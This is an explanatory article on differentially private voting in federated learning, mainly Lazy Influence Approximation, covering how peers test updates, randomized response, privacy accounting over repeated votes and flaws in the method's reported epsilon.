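# Differentially private voting on model updates in federated learning

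## Quality votes in federated learning and the privacy they need

Federated learning lets several parties, such as millions of phones or a handful of hospitals, train one machine learning model without pooling their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. Nobody else can check the records, and some changes will be bad, either because they come from mislabelled or corrupted data or because an attacker designed them to do harm. One remedy is to have other parties test each change on their own data and vote on whether it helped. Those votes reveal something about the private data used in the tests. Differential privacy can limit this leak by setting a mathematical bound on how much an output can reveal about its inputs.

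### A training round

H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced the name "federated learning" in 2016, with mobile devices in mind. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish that "cross-device" setting, where a phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, from a "cross-silo" setting of typically 2 to 100 organisations that can take part round after round. A round runs in much the same way in both:

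1. The server, or coordinator, picks the parties for this round and broadcasts the current model to them. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters w.
2. Each party k trains the model on its own data. It adjusts the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, and arrives at new parameters w_k.
3. The party sends back its update, Δ_k = w_k − w.
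4. The coordinator averages the updates, adds the average to w, and starts the next round with the result.

In federated averaging, the standard algorithm, the coordinator takes a weighted average, as *CARVY-FL* (2026) describes. The weights usually follow the amount of data each party holds. If party k has n_k training examples out of n in total, the new model is

w_new = w + Σ_k (n_k / n) · Δ_k.

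On phones, Avent and colleagues put the usual scale at 50 to 5,000 devices per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds.

The coordinator receives only Δ_k from each party, so it cannot check whether the party's labels were right or whether the party trained at all. Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2022), in *A Practical Influence Approximation for Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning*, give a motivating example on images of handwritten digits. They replaced some participants' labels with random ones and judged the model practically unusable once 5 to 10% of participants had such data. A deliberate attacker can be harder to notice. In a backdoor attack, the poisoned update makes the model misclassify only certain inputs the attacker has chosen and leaves its ordinary accuracy intact.

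### Why let the other parties do the testing

The obvious way to check updates is for the coordinator to test each one on its own data. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) describes a system in which the server scores every update on a private validation set, pays for the good ones and rejects the rest. This works if the server has suitable test data, but Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury point out in *PoCQ* (2026) that it often has none. A federation of hospitals would struggle to assemble any because the records it would need cannot leave the hospitals.

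A coordinator without test data can still compare the updates with one another and discount the outliers. But the parties' data are usually not independent and identically distributed (non-IID), meaning that their records don't all come from the same distribution. An honest clinic with unusual patients can therefore produce an update that looks as odd as a poisoned one.

The parties, however, have the labelled data that the coordinator lacks. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, therefore had the server send models to selected clients, who tested them on their local data and reported back. They decided against letting clients report how many examples a model got right, because a malicious client could report an arbitrarily large number in favour of a poisoned model. Their clients answer only yes or no for each category of data, and the server follows the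 majority, so a dishonest answer counts for no more than one vote.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) argues that many clients with diverse data together provide a larger and richer test set than any one party is likely to hold. Its system picks a new random group of validating clients in every round. *Inferring contributions in privacy preserving federated learning*, in ERCIM News, makes a related point about a scheme for measuring contributions, which needs no common representative dataset because the participants do the evaluating.

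In Lazy Influence Approximation (LIA), designed by Rokvic and colleagues, every party is both a contributor that submits an update and a tester that tries the other parties' updates on its own test data. For each update it tests, a party votes +1 if the loss fell or −1 if it rose.

Peer testing also has weaknesses. A tester whose data lack some class of images may honestly vote against an update that would help everyone else. And nobody else can recompute a vote that rests on private data, so a lie is hard to prove. Abed and colleagues make this last objection to earlier voting systems, and their own system publishes the values behind each vote. This is possible because their validators compare updates with other updates and use no private test data.

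### What has to stay private

The contributor's training data need protection because an update can reveal them. Avent and colleagues warn that plain federated learning has no formal privacy guarantee, and that someone who knows the previous model and a party's gradient (the direction and size of the training step) can sometimes infer a training example. For example, suppose a small model predicts w·x + b from a record x, the true value is y, and the loss is ½(w·x + b − y)². After training on that one record, the gradient for the weights w is r·x and the gradient for b is r, where r is the error w·x + b − y. Anyone who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to get x exactly, provided r is not zero, and then use the model to work out y. Real updates combine many records and many steps, which makes the inference harder but not impossible. Peer testing also exposes the update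 to more parties, since the testers need to see at least part of it.

Votes put the tester's test data at risk. Each vote is a single bit, but it is computed from private records, and a tester may cast many votes. Rokvic and colleagues give two reasons for keeping these data secret. First, the records may be sensitive, and in a crowdsourcing market their owner may also make a living from them. Second, secrecy keeps the test meaningful, because a contributor who knew the test records could fit its update to them and reduce the loss on those records regardless of how the model performed on other data. Andreina and colleagues rely on the same idea in their defence against backdoors, since an attacker who cannot predict the validation data will find it harder to craft an update that passes.

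A visible vote, or a numerical score in systems that use one, would show what one named party thought of another's contribution, even if it disclosed nothing about any single record. Those two parties may be competitors. The vote or score also hints at how similar their data are.

How much protection this requires depends on what the parties might do. Rokvic and colleagues assume that the participants and the coordinator are "honest but curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn about each other's data from the messages they see. Such a coordinator counts the votes correctly but keeps a copy of every one. This assumption fits the confidentiality reason well, but it is less suited to the worry about contributors who fit their updates to the test, because a party that does this is already cheating. Andreina and colleagues make a harsher assumption, that some of the clients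 chosen in a round, but fewer than half, may deviate from the protocol in any way.

### Randomized response and the definition of differential privacy

The simplest tool for hiding a vote is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people would rather not answer truthfully. In Warner's version, chance decided whether the respondent reacted to a sensitive statement or to its opposite. A version with coins is now more familiar. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) gives the following example of it.

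A tester can randomize its yes-or-no vote on an update in the same way that people can randomize their answers to a survey. Suppose a health survey asks 1,000 people whether they have a certain condition. Each person flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again, and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the condition says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone without it says "yes" with probability 1/4. A single "yes" doesn't prove that someone has the condition, but an analyst can still estimate how many people do. If 600 people have it, the expected number of "yes" answers is 600 × 3/4 + 400 × 1/4 = 550. An analyst who sees 550 subtracts the 250 that the random answers should produce, doubles the remaining 300 and gets 600.

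Differential privacy puts a number on this kind of protection. Let A be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one protected unit, such as one person's record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ = 0, the condition means that changing one unit can make no output more than e^ε times as likely. In the coin survey, the worst ratio is 3/4 to 1/4, or 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data.

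Suppose an observer initially considers D and D′ equally likely to be the data. After seeing the output, the observer can be at most 73% sure of the right one if ε = 1, and 75% sure in the coin survey. At ε = 10 the limit is above 99.99%, so it barely constrains the observer. Karmitsa and colleagues report that people who release simple statistics usually choose a value below 1, while those who train deep networks often go up to 10.

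The δ term permits a small chance that the guarantee fails. The usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because a procedure that publishes the full record of one person chosen at random can satisfy the definition with δ only slightly above 1/n. Randomized response works without a δ term, but Gaussian noise (noise drawn from a bell curve), which designers commonly add to model updates, requires one.

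Two properties make the definition practical for voting. The first is post-processing, which means that further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the raw data again. A coordinator can add up randomized votes, compare the sum with a threshold and publish the verdict without any further loss of privacy for the testers. The second is composition. When several outputs draw on the same data, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. A hospital that uses one test set to judge ten updates, with ε = 0.5 and fresh randomness each time, has a weaker total guarantee of ε = 5. This is why people speak of a privacy budget. Finer accounting can give a total that grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of outputs when each ε is small, but with a slightly larger δ.

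### One record or everything a party holds

A value of ε is hard to interpret without knowing what unit it protects. Record-level privacy is defined over datasets that differ in a single data point, and client-level privacy (called user-level in some papers) over datasets that differ in all of one party's data. Avent and colleagues call the client-level guarantee stronger because one party generally contributes many records.

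The gap can be large. If a party holds 50 records, a record-level ε of 0.1 implies only a guarantee of ε = 50 × 0.1 = 5 for all of them together. The record-level figure may be enough for a hospital that worries about individual patients, but it should not satisfy a company that wants to hide what its whole dataset looks like.

The protected unit also affects how the privacy losses from a party's two roles combine. Suppose a party trains its updates on one set of records and tests other parties' updates on a separate set. If the unit is a single record, each record incurs privacy loss only from the role that uses it. If the unit is the client, the two losses add because both sets belong to the same client.

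### Where to add the noise

Each party can add noise itself before it sends anything. This is called local differential privacy, and the coin survey is an example. The guarantee covers any two inputs the party might have had, and it holds however the coordinator behaves. The noise makes the result less accurate. With 1,000 respondents and two coins each, the estimate of 600 has a standard deviation of about 27 people.

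In the central model, a trusted coordinator can get a much more accurate count by collecting the true answers and adding noise once, to the total. One person can change the count by at most 1, so a little noise is enough. For the same ε of ln 3, Laplace noise (a standard choice for counts) has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. That error stays the same as the survey grows, while the error from individual coin flips grows with the square root of the number of respondents. But everyone must trust the coordinator with their raw answers, and an honest-but-curious coordinator will read them.

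The distributed model aims for the accuracy of the central model without a trusted coordinator. It uses secure summation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total of the parties' inputs. Karmitsa and colleagues describe a simple version with two servers. Each respondent picks a random number r, sends r to one server and sends the answer minus r to the other, with all arithmetic modulo a number at least as large as the number of respondents. Either server alone sees only random numbers. Each server adds up what it receives, and the two sums together give the exact count. Secure summation does not provide differential privacy by itself, since 99 colluding voters could subtract their own votes from the exact total of 100 votes and learn the last one. So each party also adds a small share of noise to its input, and the shares add up to about as much noise as a trusted coordinator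 would have used. Privacy then depends on the two servers not colluding and on enough parties adding their share.

In peer testing, secure summation works better for votes than for updates. The coordinator needs only the total of the votes, but testers cannot judge an individual update that the protocol hides. Andreina and colleagues avoid this conflict by having clients vote on the combined model, so a rejection discards every update from that round, including the honest ones. LIA keeps the updates separate and has each party add noise to both the update it sends and the vote it casts. It loses more accuracy as a result, but the parties do not have to trust the coordinator with their updates or votes.

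## How one round of private voting works

Each vote in LIA is a rough estimate of the new data's influence, the statistical term for how much a model improves when that data joins its training set. Computing influence in federated learning would take far too long and would require data that nobody can see, so LIA tests a briefly trained version of the model instead and keeps only the sign of the result. Rokvic and colleagues described the algorithm in 2022, and another version of the text appeared in 2024. The LIA settings and counts below come from the 2022 text.

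### Influence, and why LIA does not compute it

Let Z be a training set, L(z, w) the loss of a model with parameters w on an example z, and R(Z, w) the average of that loss over Z. Training looks for the w that makes R(Z, w) as small as possible. Rokvic and colleagues define the influence of a new example z_j as

I(z_j, Z) = min_w R(Z, w) − min_w R(Z ∪ {z_j}, w),

which is the fall in the minimum average loss when z_j joins the data. A positive value counts as an improvement.

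Taken literally, this definition lets an example score well merely by being easy to fit, because both averages run over training data and the second includes the new example itself. Suppose the model is a single number w, the loss is (z − w)², and the training set is {0, 2}. The best w is 1, with an average loss of 1. Adding the example 1 leaves the best w unchanged but lowers the average loss to 2/3, so the influence is 1/3. *Privately computing influence in regression models*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory by Richardson, Rokvic and colleagues, avoids this by measuring the loss on a separate test set for models trained with and without z_j. The example 1 then scores zero because it doesn't change the model. LIA's votes are closer to this version, since testers use data the contributor never trained on.

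Under either definition, someone has to fully train the model with and without the new data, and repeat this for every contributor. That person would also need everyone's training data.

In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an approximation from robust statistics that avoids the retraining. If ŵ stands for the trained parameters, the effect of a training example z_j on the loss at a test example z_test is roughly

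I_approx(z_j, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, ŵ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_j, ŵ).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves around ŵ. Multiplying the new example's gradient by −H⁻¹ gives the direction in which the parameters would move, and dividing the result by n, the number of training examples, gives approximately how far. The test gradient then converts that move into a change in test loss.

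With the minus sign in front, a helpful example gets a negative value because it lowers the test loss. Rokvic and colleagues keep the minus sign even though they count positive influence as good. Richardson and colleagues drop it and divide by n, which makes positive values good. In the single-number model with the loss ½(z − w)², H = 1. If ten training examples average 5, the new example is 7 and the test example is 8, the gradients are −2 for the new example and −3 for the test example. Richardson and colleagues' version then predicts that the test loss will fall by (−2)(−3)/10 = 0.6. Retraining with the new example moves w from 5 to about 5.18, and the test loss falls by 0.53. With 100 training examples, the predicted fall is 0.06 and the actual fall is 0.059.

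The Hessian is hard to compute and invert for deep networks. A model with m parameters has a Hessian with m² entries, and forming and inverting it takes on the order of nm² + m³ operations. For ResNet-18, an image network with about 12 million parameters, the Hessian has about 144 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix, but Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2025), who extend LIA in *Lazy But Effective*, report that even this shortcut caused time and memory problems on their local machines. The formula also assumes a strictly convex loss, so that H has an inverse. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues name non-invertible Hessians as a main reason classical influence functions work poorly for deep networks, and they replace the inversion with statistics estimated by sampling.

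The formula is also hard to use in federated learning because it combines a gradient from the contributor's data, a gradient from the tester's data and a Hessian from everyone's training data. Rokvic and colleagues object that the parties would have to transfer all of the training or test data in every round.

Even if the Hessian took less compute, influence estimates might still miss bad data. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports that these estimates tend to become ineffective once a model has converged on noisy training data, however accurately one estimates the change in parameters. LIA evaluates an update before it enters the shared model, which should help, but it gives no protection in later rounds if bad updates have already got through.

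### Why the sign is enough

A filter either accepts or rejects a contributor, so it needs only the sign of the influence score, not its size. Each tester doesn't have to get the sign right every time, because the coordinator pools many votes. The sign is also easier to protect because a vote has only two possible values, so a tester can apply randomized response to it directly. An influence score has no natural upper limit, so the tester would have to cap it before adding noise.

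The vote gives a tester whose loss barely rose as much weight as one whose loss fell sharply, so it can go against an update that lowers the average loss. Suppose an update raises the loss of 60 testers by 0.01 each and lowers the loss of the other 40 by 1 each. The average loss falls by 0.394, but the testers vote 60 to 40 against the update.

### From the warm-up model to the vote

One round of LIA runs as follows:

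1. The coordinator trains a first model on a small "warm-up" dataset of its own. In later rounds it uses the current shared model.
2. It broadcasts the model's parameters w to all parties.
3. Each contributor freezes every layer except the last and trains that layer for a few epochs (passes over the data) on a batch of its own training examples.
4. The contributor applies clipping, adds Gaussian noise and sends the resulting last layer to every other party.
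5. Each tester measures the loss on its own test data, first with w and then with the contributor's last layer in place, and derives a vote of +1 or −1.
6. The tester randomizes the vote and sends it to the coordinator.
7. The coordinator adds up the votes on each contributor, computes a threshold and rejects the contributors whose totals fall below it.
8. It updates the shared model using the accepted contributors.

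The warm-up data are hard to reconcile with the case for peer testing, which assumes that the coordinator has no suitable data. Rokvic and colleagues set aside about 1% of each dataset for the warm-up. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, that is roughly 600 labelled images. The coordinator could also test updates on these images, but peer testing provides a much larger test. In a simulation with 100 parties, each party had 100 training examples and 50 test examples, so each contributor's update was tested on 99 × 50 = 4,950 examples.

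Training stops early to save time and to keep the last layer from overfitting to its 100 examples. In the simulations, contributors trained for one to nine epochs, and one epoch gave clearly worse filtering than three. Rokvic and colleagues later timed the lazy method against exact influence. They used a ResNet-18 model trained on 9,900 examples and computed the exact influence of another 100 by training a new model on all 10,000 until it met a convergence threshold. The lazy method was 40 to 500 times faster, depending on the threshold. The comparison did not measure how often the two methods agree on the sign. The evidence that lazy votes usually have the right sign comes mainly from how well they separate good contributors from bad ones in simulations.

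The last layer made up only 0.009% of the weights in the model, a Vision Transformer. That figure fits the standard "base" size, which has about 86 million parameters. Its last layer takes 768 inputs and produces one output per class, so with ten classes it has 768 × 10 + 10 = 7,690 parameters. At four bytes each, a contributor sends about 31 kilobytes to each tester, or 3 megabytes to all 99, compared with about 34 gigabytes for the whole model. With 100 classes, the layer's share of the weights would be about ten times as large. Each tester already has the frozen layers from the coordinator's broadcast, so it can put the complete model together. Sending only the last layer also means the contributor has to add noise to fewer numbers.

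The tester then compares two losses. If T_B is the test set of tester B, and w_A is the model with the noisy last layer from contributor A, the vote is

v = sign( Σ_{z ∈ T_B} [ L(z, w) − L(z, w_A) ] ).

Suppose B has three test examples. Under the old model their losses are 1.2, 0.8 and 2.0, and under A's version they are 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5. The differences are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 0.6, so B's true vote is +1. With some probability p, B replaces this vote with the result of a fair coin flip before sending it.

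In their overview of the method, Rokvic and colleagues say that the tester takes a sign for each test point and aggregates the signs, whereas the equation adds up the differences and takes the sign of the total. Both rules give +1 in the example, where the loss fell on two of the three points. The results differ if A's losses are 1.1, 0.7 and 2.9, which means the model has improved slightly on two points and become much worse on the third. Counting signs still gives +1, but the differences 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9 add up to −0.7, so the equation gives −1. The equation accounts for how much each loss changed, but this also means that one mislabelled or very unusual test record can decide the vote. *Lazy But Effective* also uses the sum of differences, which suggests that the equation is the intended rule. The privacy guarantee for a single vote is the same under both rules, because the tester randomizes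 one bit either way.

The overview also has the tester run a few training epochs, but in the pseudocode only the contributor trains and the tester evaluates. The pseudocode version makes more sense because the tester does not have the contributor's training data.

### The tally and the threshold

The number of votes grows roughly with the square of the number of parties. With 100 parties, the coordinator receives 99 votes on each contributor, or 9,900 in all. With 500 parties, it would receive 249,500. For this reason, Rokvic and colleagues suggest a federation could run the test only once for each party, when that party joins. Testing periodically during training would use the most resources, but they expect it to give the best results.

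The coordinator adds up the votes on each contributor and accepts those whose total is above a threshold. The overview uses a simple majority rule, which sets the threshold at zero. The detailed method instead uses k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into k groups so that each number is in the group with the nearest mean. LIA sorts the totals into two groups and sets the threshold halfway between the two means.

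Suppose that 99 testers have voted on six contributors and that the totals after noise are 31, 27, 23, 19, −11 and −17. The two groups have means of 25 and −14, so the threshold is 5.5 and the coordinator rejects the last two contributors. A majority rule would have done the same. But if five contributors have totals of 61, 55, 49, 13 and 7, a majority rule accepts them all, while the k-means rule finds means of 55 and 10, sets the threshold at 32.5 and rejects the last two. A sensible threshold depends on how much noise the testers add and how much their data differ, and the k-means rule adapts to both without anyone having to set the threshold by hand.

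This flexibility causes a problem when every contributor is honest, because k-means with two groups will split any set of differing totals. If the only contributors are the four with totals of 31, 27, 23 and 19, it splits them into pairs with means of 29 and 21, and the coordinator rejects two honest parties even though noise alone could explain the difference. The simulations in the 2022 text did not test this case, since 30% of the contributors always had corrupted data. A federation that expects few bad contributors would need a further check, such as rejecting nobody when the two means are close.

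The pseudocode has the coordinator filter contributors one at a time, but the coordinator cannot compute the threshold until it has everyone's totals. Whether a contributor passes the filter therefore depends partly on who else took part in the round.

In the final step of the pseudocode, the coordinator updates the model "using data from unfiltered participants". The coordinator never receives the data, so this presumably means averaging updates as in ordinary federated learning, but it is unclear which updates. They could be the noisy last layers that the testers judged, or the accepted participants could train the whole model and send fuller updates. In the second case, the testers would not have tested what the coordinator adds to the model. Each fuller update would also need its own noise, and its privacy loss would add to that of the first update.

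### Where the design came from

Richardson and colleagues introduced the roles of contributor, tester and coordinator in a paper from around 2020. They worked with linear and logistic regression, where the Hessian is small enough to use. The coordinator sent the inverse Hessian to the contributor, which computed how far its data would shift the parameters. The coordinator then passed this shift to the tester, which returned an influence score.

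They also found a defect in Koh and Liang's formula. At the trained optimum, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, so their influence scores average zero even when the typical example is useful. Adding second-order terms largely fixed this. On a red wine quality dataset, the exact influence and the corrected formula both averaged 2.619 millionths, while the original formula gave practically zero.

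Scoring examples one by one could also overstate a batch's effect, because the examples partly repeat one another. In a model for linear regression, when a first batch of 100 examples is added to 500 starting examples, the individual scores would add up to about 31% more than the batch's real effect. LIA avoids this by testing the whole batch's effect at once.

The 2020 protocol protected privacy by having the contributor reveal fewer numbers than its batch contained, which left too few equations to solve for the records. With d attributes per record, the batch needed more than d(d + 2)/(d + 1) examples, so the wine data, with 11 attributes, required at least 12. Richardson and colleagues had avoided differential privacy because it reduces accuracy, but they acknowledged that an observer with background knowledge about the data could make correct inferences with high probability. Differential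 privacy holds whatever the observer already knows, so LIA used it despite the added noise.

Rokvic, Danassis and Faltings (2022) first presented LIA at a workshop on federated learning at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in *Privacy-Preserving Data Filtering in Federated Learning Using Influence Approximation*. Sai Praneeth Karimireddy joined them for the 2024 version, which has LIA in its title and appeared at the IEEE International Conference on Big Data. Rokvic (2025) then included the method in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning*, a doctoral thesis at EPFL supervised by Faltings.

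The thesis also extends LIA to cases where parties need different models, and *Lazy But Effective* presents a system of this kind called pFedLIA. It computes the same summed difference in loss as LIA but keeps the full value instead of only the sign, because the size helps show whose data resemble one's own. Each party can use k-means to sort the others into a helpful and an unhelpful group, or a coordinator can collect all the scores and form the groups. Rokvic and colleagues tested pFedLIA with 100 parties, dividing the classes of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, among five groups of parties. It reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for the best rival method and 68.3% for a version that was given the correct groups from the start.

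The pFedLIA algorithm has no step that adds noise to the scores. If each party does its own sorting, the scores stay with the party that computed them, but if a coordinator does it, the coordinator sees every party's exact score for every other party, which is the kind of information LIA's randomized votes hide. Scores with a magnitude are also useful for weighting updates by their estimated value. *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothed influence scores to guide how the coordinator combines updates. LIA gives up this finer control so that each tester has only one bit to protect.

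## What the proofs guarantee for a randomized vote

A tester in LIA protects its one-bit vote with an adjustable version of the coin survey. It chooses a probability p of replacing its true vote with a fair coin flip. A single vote randomized this way has a simple, exact privacy guarantee. But a tester usually casts many votes from the same test data, and the guarantee for all of them together is much weaker.

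### A single vote

The coin matches the true vote half the time, so the tester reports the true vote with probability (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2 and the opposite vote with probability p/2.

Now take any two test sets, T and T′, that the tester might hold. If both lead to the same true vote, each report is equally likely under either, and an observer learns nothing about which one the tester has. If T leads to +1 and T′ to −1, a report of +1 is more likely under T by a factor of

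(1 − p/2) / (p/2),

and a report of −1 is more likely under T′ by the same factor. No other reports are possible, so the definition of differential privacy holds with δ = 0 and

per-vote ε = ln((1 − p/2) / (p/2)).

At p = 1, every report is a coin flip and ε is 0. At p = 0.5, the mechanism is the coin survey, with ε = ln 3. As p approaches 0, ε grows without limit. Lecture slides from Purdue University give a general rule: for a question with d possible answers, the respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1). For a yes-or-no question and ε = 1, this probability is 73%. LIA's testers also report truthfully 73% of the time when p = 0.54, and the per-vote formula gives ε = 1 for that p.

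The proof holds for any update and for an observer with any background knowledge. Suppose a contributor builds an update that lowers the loss only on test sets that include a certain patient's scan. The true vote would then reveal whether the tester has the scan. If the tester randomizes the vote with a per-vote ε of 0.5, an observer who started out 50% sure can become at most 62% sure. The proof assumes that nobody else can predict the tester's coin flips.

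The proof does not depend on the size of the test set. T and T′ may differ in one record or in all 50, because even a completely different test set can at most reverse one bit. A per-vote ε of 0.5 is therefore both a record-level and a client-level guarantee, though the two usually differ.

The drawback is that randomized response adds as much noise as if a single record always decided the vote, which is rarely true of a set of 50. A tester protecting only individual records could limit each record's loss difference to between −1 and 1, add up the differences, add Laplace noise with a scale of 4, and send the sign of the result. Replacing one record changes the sum by at most 2, so the record-level ε is 2/4 = 0.5. If the sum were 12, the noise would reverse the vote 2.5% of the time, compared with 38% for randomized response at the same ε. But the ε for the whole test set would be about 13,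 because replacing all 50 records could move the sum from 50 to −50.

### LIA's factor of 2

Rokvic and colleagues calculate ε with a different formula:

reported ε = 2 ln((1 − p/2) / (p/2)).

This is twice the exact figure. The formula comes from RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting statistics from users' software (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014). The factor of 2 is correct there because RAPPOR spreads each answer over several bits.

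A RAPPOR client typically reports a string, such as a web address. The client starts with a row of k zeros, called a Bloom filter. Each of h hash functions maps the string to one position in the row, and the client sets the bits at those positions to 1. It then randomizes each bit separately, keeping it with probability 1 − f and otherwise replacing it with a coin flip, so f corresponds to LIA's p.

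Suppose h = 2, and one string sets bits 1 and 2 while another sets bits 3 and 4. The two rows differ in four places. At each of these places, the randomized bit can favour one string over the other by a factor of up to (1 − f/2)/(f/2). The client randomizes the bits independently, so the factors multiply and their logarithms add. Two strings can differ in at most 2h bits, which gives the formula in Erlingsson and colleagues' theorem:

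ε = 2h ln((1 − f/2) / (f/2)).

With h = 1, this is LIA's formula. The 2 remains because even the simplest version of RAPPOR uses a separate bit for each possible answer. In a survey with two categories, the client would encode one as 10 and the other as 01, so changing the category would change both bits. LIA's formula would be right if each tester sent one randomized bit for "helped" and another for "harmed". But each tester randomizes and sends a single value, so the formula should not include the 2. The RAPPOR paper gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, for a yes-or-no question with two coins, whereas LIA's formula would give 2.2.

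The error is on the safe side, since each vote has stronger privacy than LIA reports:

| Reported ε | p | Truthful reports | Per-vote ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.876 | 56% | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.815 | 59% | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.755 | 62% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 73% | 1 |

As a result, testers also add more noise than they need to. A tester that accepts a true ε of 1 could report truthfully 73% of the time instead of 62%, which would give the coordinator a less noisy tally.

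### Ninety-nine votes from the same data

In a federation of 100 parties, each tester votes on 99 contributors using the same test records every time. If the tester adds fresh noise to each vote, the privacy losses add up. At a reported ε of 1, the per-vote ε is 0.5 and the total ε is 99 × 0.5 = 49.5.

Simple addition assumes that every vote gives away as much as it possibly can, which is very unlikely to happen 99 times in a row. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, which Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke introduced in 2016, takes advantage of this. It measures privacy loss with a number ρ, which is at most ε²/2 for a mechanism that satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0. The ρ values of separate outputs add up, and the total converts back to an ordinary guarantee through

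ε_total = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

Each vote has ρ = 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so 99 votes have ρ = 12.375. With δ = 0.00001, the total ε is about 36. An exact calculation for 99 randomized votes gives about 31. The privacy guarantee is very weak at either value.

A simple attack shows how information can build up over repeated reports. Suppose the 99 contributors all send the same update. The tester then has the same true vote each time but adds new noise to every report. Each report is right only 62% of the time, but the coordinator can take the majority of the 99 and find the true vote with a probability above 99%. Erlingsson and colleagues give a similar example for a repeated survey question. Suppose someone answers "yes" 75 times out of 100 in the two-coin survey, and both true answers were equally likely at the start. The chance that the true answer is "no" is then about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴, because there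 are 50 more "yes" answers than "no" answers, and each extra "yes" triples the odds in favour of a true "yes".

Honest contributors send different updates, so most records will lose less privacy than the total suggests. If replacing a certain record would change only four of the 99 votes, the privacy loss for that replacement is at most ε = 4 × 0.5 = 2. But differential privacy has to hold for every record, and under LIA's voting rule a single unusual record can decide many votes. For client-level privacy, the total is a more realistic guide, since a completely different test set could easily change a large share of the votes.

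Rokvic and colleagues summarize LIA's guarantee as ε ≤ 1. This bound is correct, and even conservative, for one vote, but it does not cover what the coordinator can learn about a tester's data over a round. They also recommend adding participants to filter well at a small ε. With fresh noise, this increases each tester's total ε, because the tester must also vote on every new participant. In a federation of 500, a tester casts 499 votes per round, for a total ε of 249.5 by simple addition or about 116 with the ρ method. Further rounds on the same test data add to this total.

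The problem affects local differential privacy in general. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (2017), a paper on usage data from people's devices, describes local guarantees as very strong for one round of collection but says they degrade quickly when collection continues.

### Storing the noisy answer

RAPPOR handles repeated reports by having the client randomize its real answer only once. The client stores the noisy answer and uses it in place of the real one from then on. An observer who collects a thousand reports can at best work out the stored noisy answer. If the client produced that answer with the two-coin survey, ε stays at ln 3 however many times the client reports.

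The client also adds a second layer of noise by randomizing the stored bits afresh before each report, partly because a fixed row of bits could be used to track the client. This layer also means that one report reveals less than a long series. Erlingsson and colleagues tested RAPPOR on the names of programs running on 10,133 Windows computers, with settings that gave ε = 1.07 for a single report. Their theorem limits ε to 4.39 for any number of reports on the same name. But each computer reported about 18 names on average, and every different name needs its own stored answer, so the limit for a computer's whole list could be about 18 times as high. A tester that votes on 99 different updates has the same problem.

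LIA adopts the stored answer but leaves out the second layer. Its description tells the tester to keep the noisy value and reuse it whenever it reports on the same true value. In RAPPOR, that value might be a browser's homepage, which can stay the same for months. In LIA the value is a vote, and there are only two. Read literally, the rule gives each tester one stored answer for +1 and one for −1, which it uses for every contributor. At a reported ε of 1, there are four possible outcomes:

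| Stored answer for +1 | Stored answer for −1 | Probability | What the coordinator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | 39% | Every true vote |
| −1 | +1 | 14% | Every vote reversed |
| +1 | +1 | 23.5% | +1 for every contributor |
| −1 | −1 | 23.5% | −1 for every contributor |

The stored answers differ with a probability of 53%. When they do, the coordinator sees exactly how the tester divided the contributors into two groups, though not which group the tester favoured. With no other information, the coordinator can guess that the reported votes are the true ones and be right 73% of the time. If it knows one true vote, it can work out all the others. For example, if an update is so badly corrupted that it must have raised everyone's loss, the true vote on it is −1, and the tester's report on it reveals the stored answer for −1.

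This version of the rule does not satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε. Suppose there are three contributors and two possible test sets, T and T′, which could differ in only one record. T leads to the true votes +1, +1, −1, and T′ leads to +1, −1, −1. If the tester has T, there is a 53% chance that the first two contributors get the same report and the third gets a different one. If the tester has T′, this can't happen, because the last two contributors always get the same report. Satisfying the definition with a finite ε would therefore require a δ of at least 0.53, which is far too high.

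Erlingsson and colleagues warn that storing answers is fully effective only if the true value stays the same or changes in an uncorrelated way. In their example, a client's value alternates between a and b. After enough reports, an observer can work out the two stored answers but still can't be certain what a and b are. This uncertainty helps protect a secret value such as a web address, but in peer testing the pattern of votes is itself sensitive.

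The rule makes more sense if the tester stores a separate answer for each update. This would defeat the attack with 99 identical updates, since the tester would recognize the copies and repeat its first answer. It would also prevent the coordinator from learning more by asking for the same vote twice. But 99 different updates would still require 99 draws of noise, so the total ε would again be 49.5. A dishonest contributor could also get fresh noise by changing each copy slightly, although LIA's assumption that everyone follows the protocol excludes this.

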